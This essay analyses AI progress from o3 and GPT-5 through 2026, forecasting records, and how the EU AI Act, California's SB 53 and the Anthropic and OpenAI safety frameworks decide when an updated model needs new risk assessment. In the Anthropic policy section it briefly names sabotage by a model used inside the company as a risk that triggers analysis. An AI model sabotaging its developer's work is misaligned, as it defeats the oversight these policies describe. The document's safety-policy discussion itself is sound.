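OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. With far more computation, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. François Chollet, who created the test and had long doubted that LLMs could do this, called the result a genuine breakthrough, though he also said that o3 wasn't AGI.

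Later evidence supports his view of reasoning models more than his view of o3 itself. Reasoning models improved faster than the older kind, but the two largest gains on Epoch AI's index came from o1-preview and the full o1, not o3.

Epoch AI's formula predicts that a model with o1's score of 142.67 on the index would solve about 36% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. o3 solved 75.7%, the result expected from a model at about 151. On this one test, o3 therefore did slightly better than the formula predicts for GPT-5, which came out eight months later. OpenAI had included many of the public ARC-AGI puzzles in o3's training, which may partly explain the high score. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 was also a different model and scored only 53% at its medium setting.

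Chollet's judgement is still a useful counterexample to the idea that post-training makes only minor improvements. The Decoder claims, without giving a source, that o3 shared its base model with GPT-4o. If that is right, scores on a test designed to be hard for LLMs rose from 5% to over 75% without a new pretraining run.

### GPT-5, an increment in a fast series

GPT-5 had the opposite reception in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and described the new model as incremental. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

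"Incremental" was a fair description of the GPT-5 release itself. GPT-5 can't have beaten the previous record on Epoch AI's index by more than 3.2 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. It scored almost 24 points higher than GPT-4, but users had already received most of that gain through o1, o3 and rival models, so they compared GPT-5 with the previous month's best model rather than with GPT-4.

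After GPT-5, the record rose from 150 to about 162 by June 2026, or around 14 points a year, compared with about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5. This counts strongly against the view of some critics who went further and took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was running out.

In both cases, people drew conclusions about the whole field from one release. A single release is poor evidence of the trend because the size of the improvement depends heavily on how long the developer waited between releases and which test people looked at.

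### Is a new approach needed?

Three of the best-known people who say yes disagree about what has to change. LeCun, who was still criticising current systems in April 2026, wants to replace next-token prediction with a world model. Marcus would keep neural networks but combine them with symbolic methods, because he thinks networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" was giving way to another age of research. He mainly objects that models generalise much worse than people do.

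Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus make separate claims, and one could be right without the others. A new training method that let an ordinary transformer learn from a handful of examples would resolve Sutskever's complaint, but it would not provide the world model LeCun wants or the symbols Marcus wants. It is therefore misleading to treat the three as a single camp that predicts that current AI will fail.

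The leaders of the largest AI companies are more confident in the current approach. Fortune quotes Sam Altman saying in early 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and cites Dario Amodei's view that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. It also notes that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. The leaders' best argument is that benchmark scores have since kept rising at about the same rate, and models can complete much longer tasks, even though no one has replaced the LLM.

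The weaknesses the AAAI panel identified are a way to test this argument. According to The Decoder, the panel said that models struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, lacked structured memory of past events, and had gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the real world. Planning has improved a good deal, judging by METR's measurements of long software tasks. A harness can supply some memory by storing notes and summaries, and on ARC-AGI-3 that made a large difference. But a model's parameters still don't normally change as it works, so it doesn't learn a job the way a new employee does. The most important disagreement here is probably whether good notes can substitute for that kind of learning. More benchmark gains won't settle it unless the benchmarks require months of learning.

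The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, outlines several plausible paths for AI progress by 2030 without choosing among them. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it, which reflects how little the experts agree.

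### Which judgements can anyone score?

The clearest record comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Participants gave probabilities for how well AI would do on specified tests by mid-2025. The institute later compared the answers of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

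| Test | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the group with the better general forecasting record did worse. Four related outcomes are weak evidence, because one wrong assumption about the pace of AI could make every forecast wrong. The outcomes also concern abilities rather than methods, so a forecaster could have been right about the Olympiad and wrong about whether it would take a new architecture.

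When he praised o3, Chollet also predicted that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of his test, even with heavy computation, while a smart human would still score over 95%. The released o3 scored under 3%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had changed the model, but his warning that o3 still had large gaps was correct.

Most of the other judgements are missing something needed to score them. The wager has a date but no agreed boundary. The AAAI question has neither a date nor a definition of "current approaches". Lambert gave a probability, but settling the question would require a company to disclose its architecture. Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives only the early end of a range, so 2026 could pass without AGI and not prove him wrong.

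GPT-5's critics could have made their verdict testable by adding a numerical prediction, such as that the record score on Epoch AI's index would rise by less than ten points over the following year. The record score rose by about twelve points in ten months.

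## When do developers and laws treat an updated model as a new one?

People who write safety rules have to decide which updates need new testing or paperwork, whereas GPT-5's critics could call it incremental without saying what a bigger change would look like. An update may give a model a dangerous ability that the last version lacked, but repeating every safety test for every release would be slow and expensive.

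### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, which include LLMs. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how the Act applies when someone trains such a model further. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

If the original provider does the extra training, the result is never a new model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, everything the provider builds on a large pretraining run counts as the same model, before and after release. By this definition, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model, and so are GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if they share a base. The updates are still regulated, because the provider already has duties for the model they belong to. Starting a new model presumably takes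 a new pretraining run.

If another company modifies the model, it may become the provider of a new one. The test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines use compute as an indicator:

share = compute used for the modification ÷ compute used to train the original

A company that modifies a model generally counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these thresholds are a third of 10^25 FLOP for models classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

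Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model isn't in the systemic-risk class. One third of that compute is 10^24 FLOP.

| Who trains it further | Extra compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that knows the original figure | 2 × 10^23 | 7% | Not a provider |
| A company that knows the original figure | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Provider of a new model |
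| A company that can't know or estimate it | 2 × 10^23 | 7% | Provider of a new model |
| The original developer | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Still the same model |

The companies in the first and third rows do identical work, but the third exceeds the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which applies when the original model's training compute is unknown. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make it legally riskier for others to modify its model.

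It's less clear whether a modification that uses little compute could ever count as a new model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission will judge significant changes case by case, which leaves the possibility open. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. Even then, their duties mostly cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the new provider must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission.

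### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, doesn't distinguish between the original developer and others in this way. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report is due by the time of release, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

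The phrase doesn't specify how much training or how large a gain in ability makes a modification substantial. It could refer to the work put into the update or to its effect on the model. A short round of reinforcement learning that doubles a model's score in a dangerous field would be substantial only in its effect. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a developer has modified a model by changing only its harness or safeguards and not its parameters. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different restrictions.

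A cautious developer can avoid the problem by publishing a report with every release. SB 53 also requires large developers to have a general safety framework that covers risks from using models inside the company, so the law has some effect even on models that haven't been released to the public.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

Companies' own policies used to be more specific than this. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required the company to repeat full safety assessments after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra calculation, so using twice the compute and methods twice as efficient quadruples it. The six-month limit covered improvements that might add little effective compute.

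The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's web page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. But the field sped up afterwards, and at Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2026, six months would span about seven flagship releases.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force from July (Anthropic, 2026) requires a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, regardless of what it has released. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A model used only inside the company needs such an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such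 as sabotage by the model itself.

The policy doesn't specify how large a "significant" gain is, but it sensibly requires Anthropic to measure gains from the last model it analysed. If Anthropic released five small updates without analysing them, it would have to compare the sixth with that earlier model, so the small gains would add up.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also classifies models by what they can do. The April 2025 version, introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, reduced the scale to two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Each level calls for particular safeguards.

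Under this system, cheaper variants are not exempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the fastest and least expensive, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A model can also trigger the rules before its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased Astra, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. Later that month, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards during training and preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

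### Counting inputs or testing abilities

A rule based on compute is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts and can look up the exact amount afterwards. Two auditors with access to the same records should get the same answer.

Compute is a poor measure of how much an update changes a model. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 cost about a twentieth as much as training V3, so an outside company that did the same work would probably have been far below the EU's one-third threshold. A new harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% without any training. Conversely, a company that used half the original compute to teach a model a neglected language would become the provider of a new model, even if the model was no more dangerous than before.

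As methods improve, a third of the original compute also produces a larger change. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but it is harder to check than raw compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly gain in efficiency is 2 to 50 times. Better methods alone would therefore reach Anthropic's old fourfold trigger in two years at the low end of that range and in about four months at the high end.

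Testing abilities gets closer to what matters, but it is circular, because a developer can't know whether a model is significantly more capable until it has done some of the testing. Weak testing can also miss an ability. Anthropic admits that some of its early evaluations didn't use basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. As models approach a threshold, the decision depends more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found the report's conclusion on automated research inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

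The two kinds of rule work better together. Compute or elapsed time can determine when to test, and the results can determine which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic's old policy roughly did this, and the company's regular Risk Reports keep the time limit. A fixed schedule may become more useful if AI agents take over more of the tuning, because updates could then be so frequent that it's hard to say where one version ends and the next begins.

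### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of progress as well as a model's abilities. The company worries that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in progress for reasons that probably involve automated research.

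Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

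Because these gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress more than doubles the yearly growth in effective compute. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute rises 9-fold. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, so effective compute rises 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Someone who works faster may also just spend more time waiting for something else.

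In July Anthropic revised the test to deal with a hard case. If AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of new ideas halved it, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this, because the trend might continue. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Estimates of the acceleration have approached the threshold of two, but they don't settle whether it has been reached. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which spans the threshold.

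According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thinks that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's share be substantial, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily rule out a finding that the threshold has been met.

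People who know the evidence well disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it had. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from as early as 15 July had crossed the threshold. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models hadn't.

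Zinner also reports on two documents Anthropic issued in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the 9th, Anthropic says it doesn't think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing for its stock market launch, dated the 10th, Anthropic says the company has met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows the company to rely on expectations.

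There is a good reason to allow this, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

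It is also unclear which duties now apply. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met but says its newest released model hasn't crossed it, so the declaration alone doesn't identify a model that would trigger the review. Anthropic says in the filing that it is still evaluating the implications. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).
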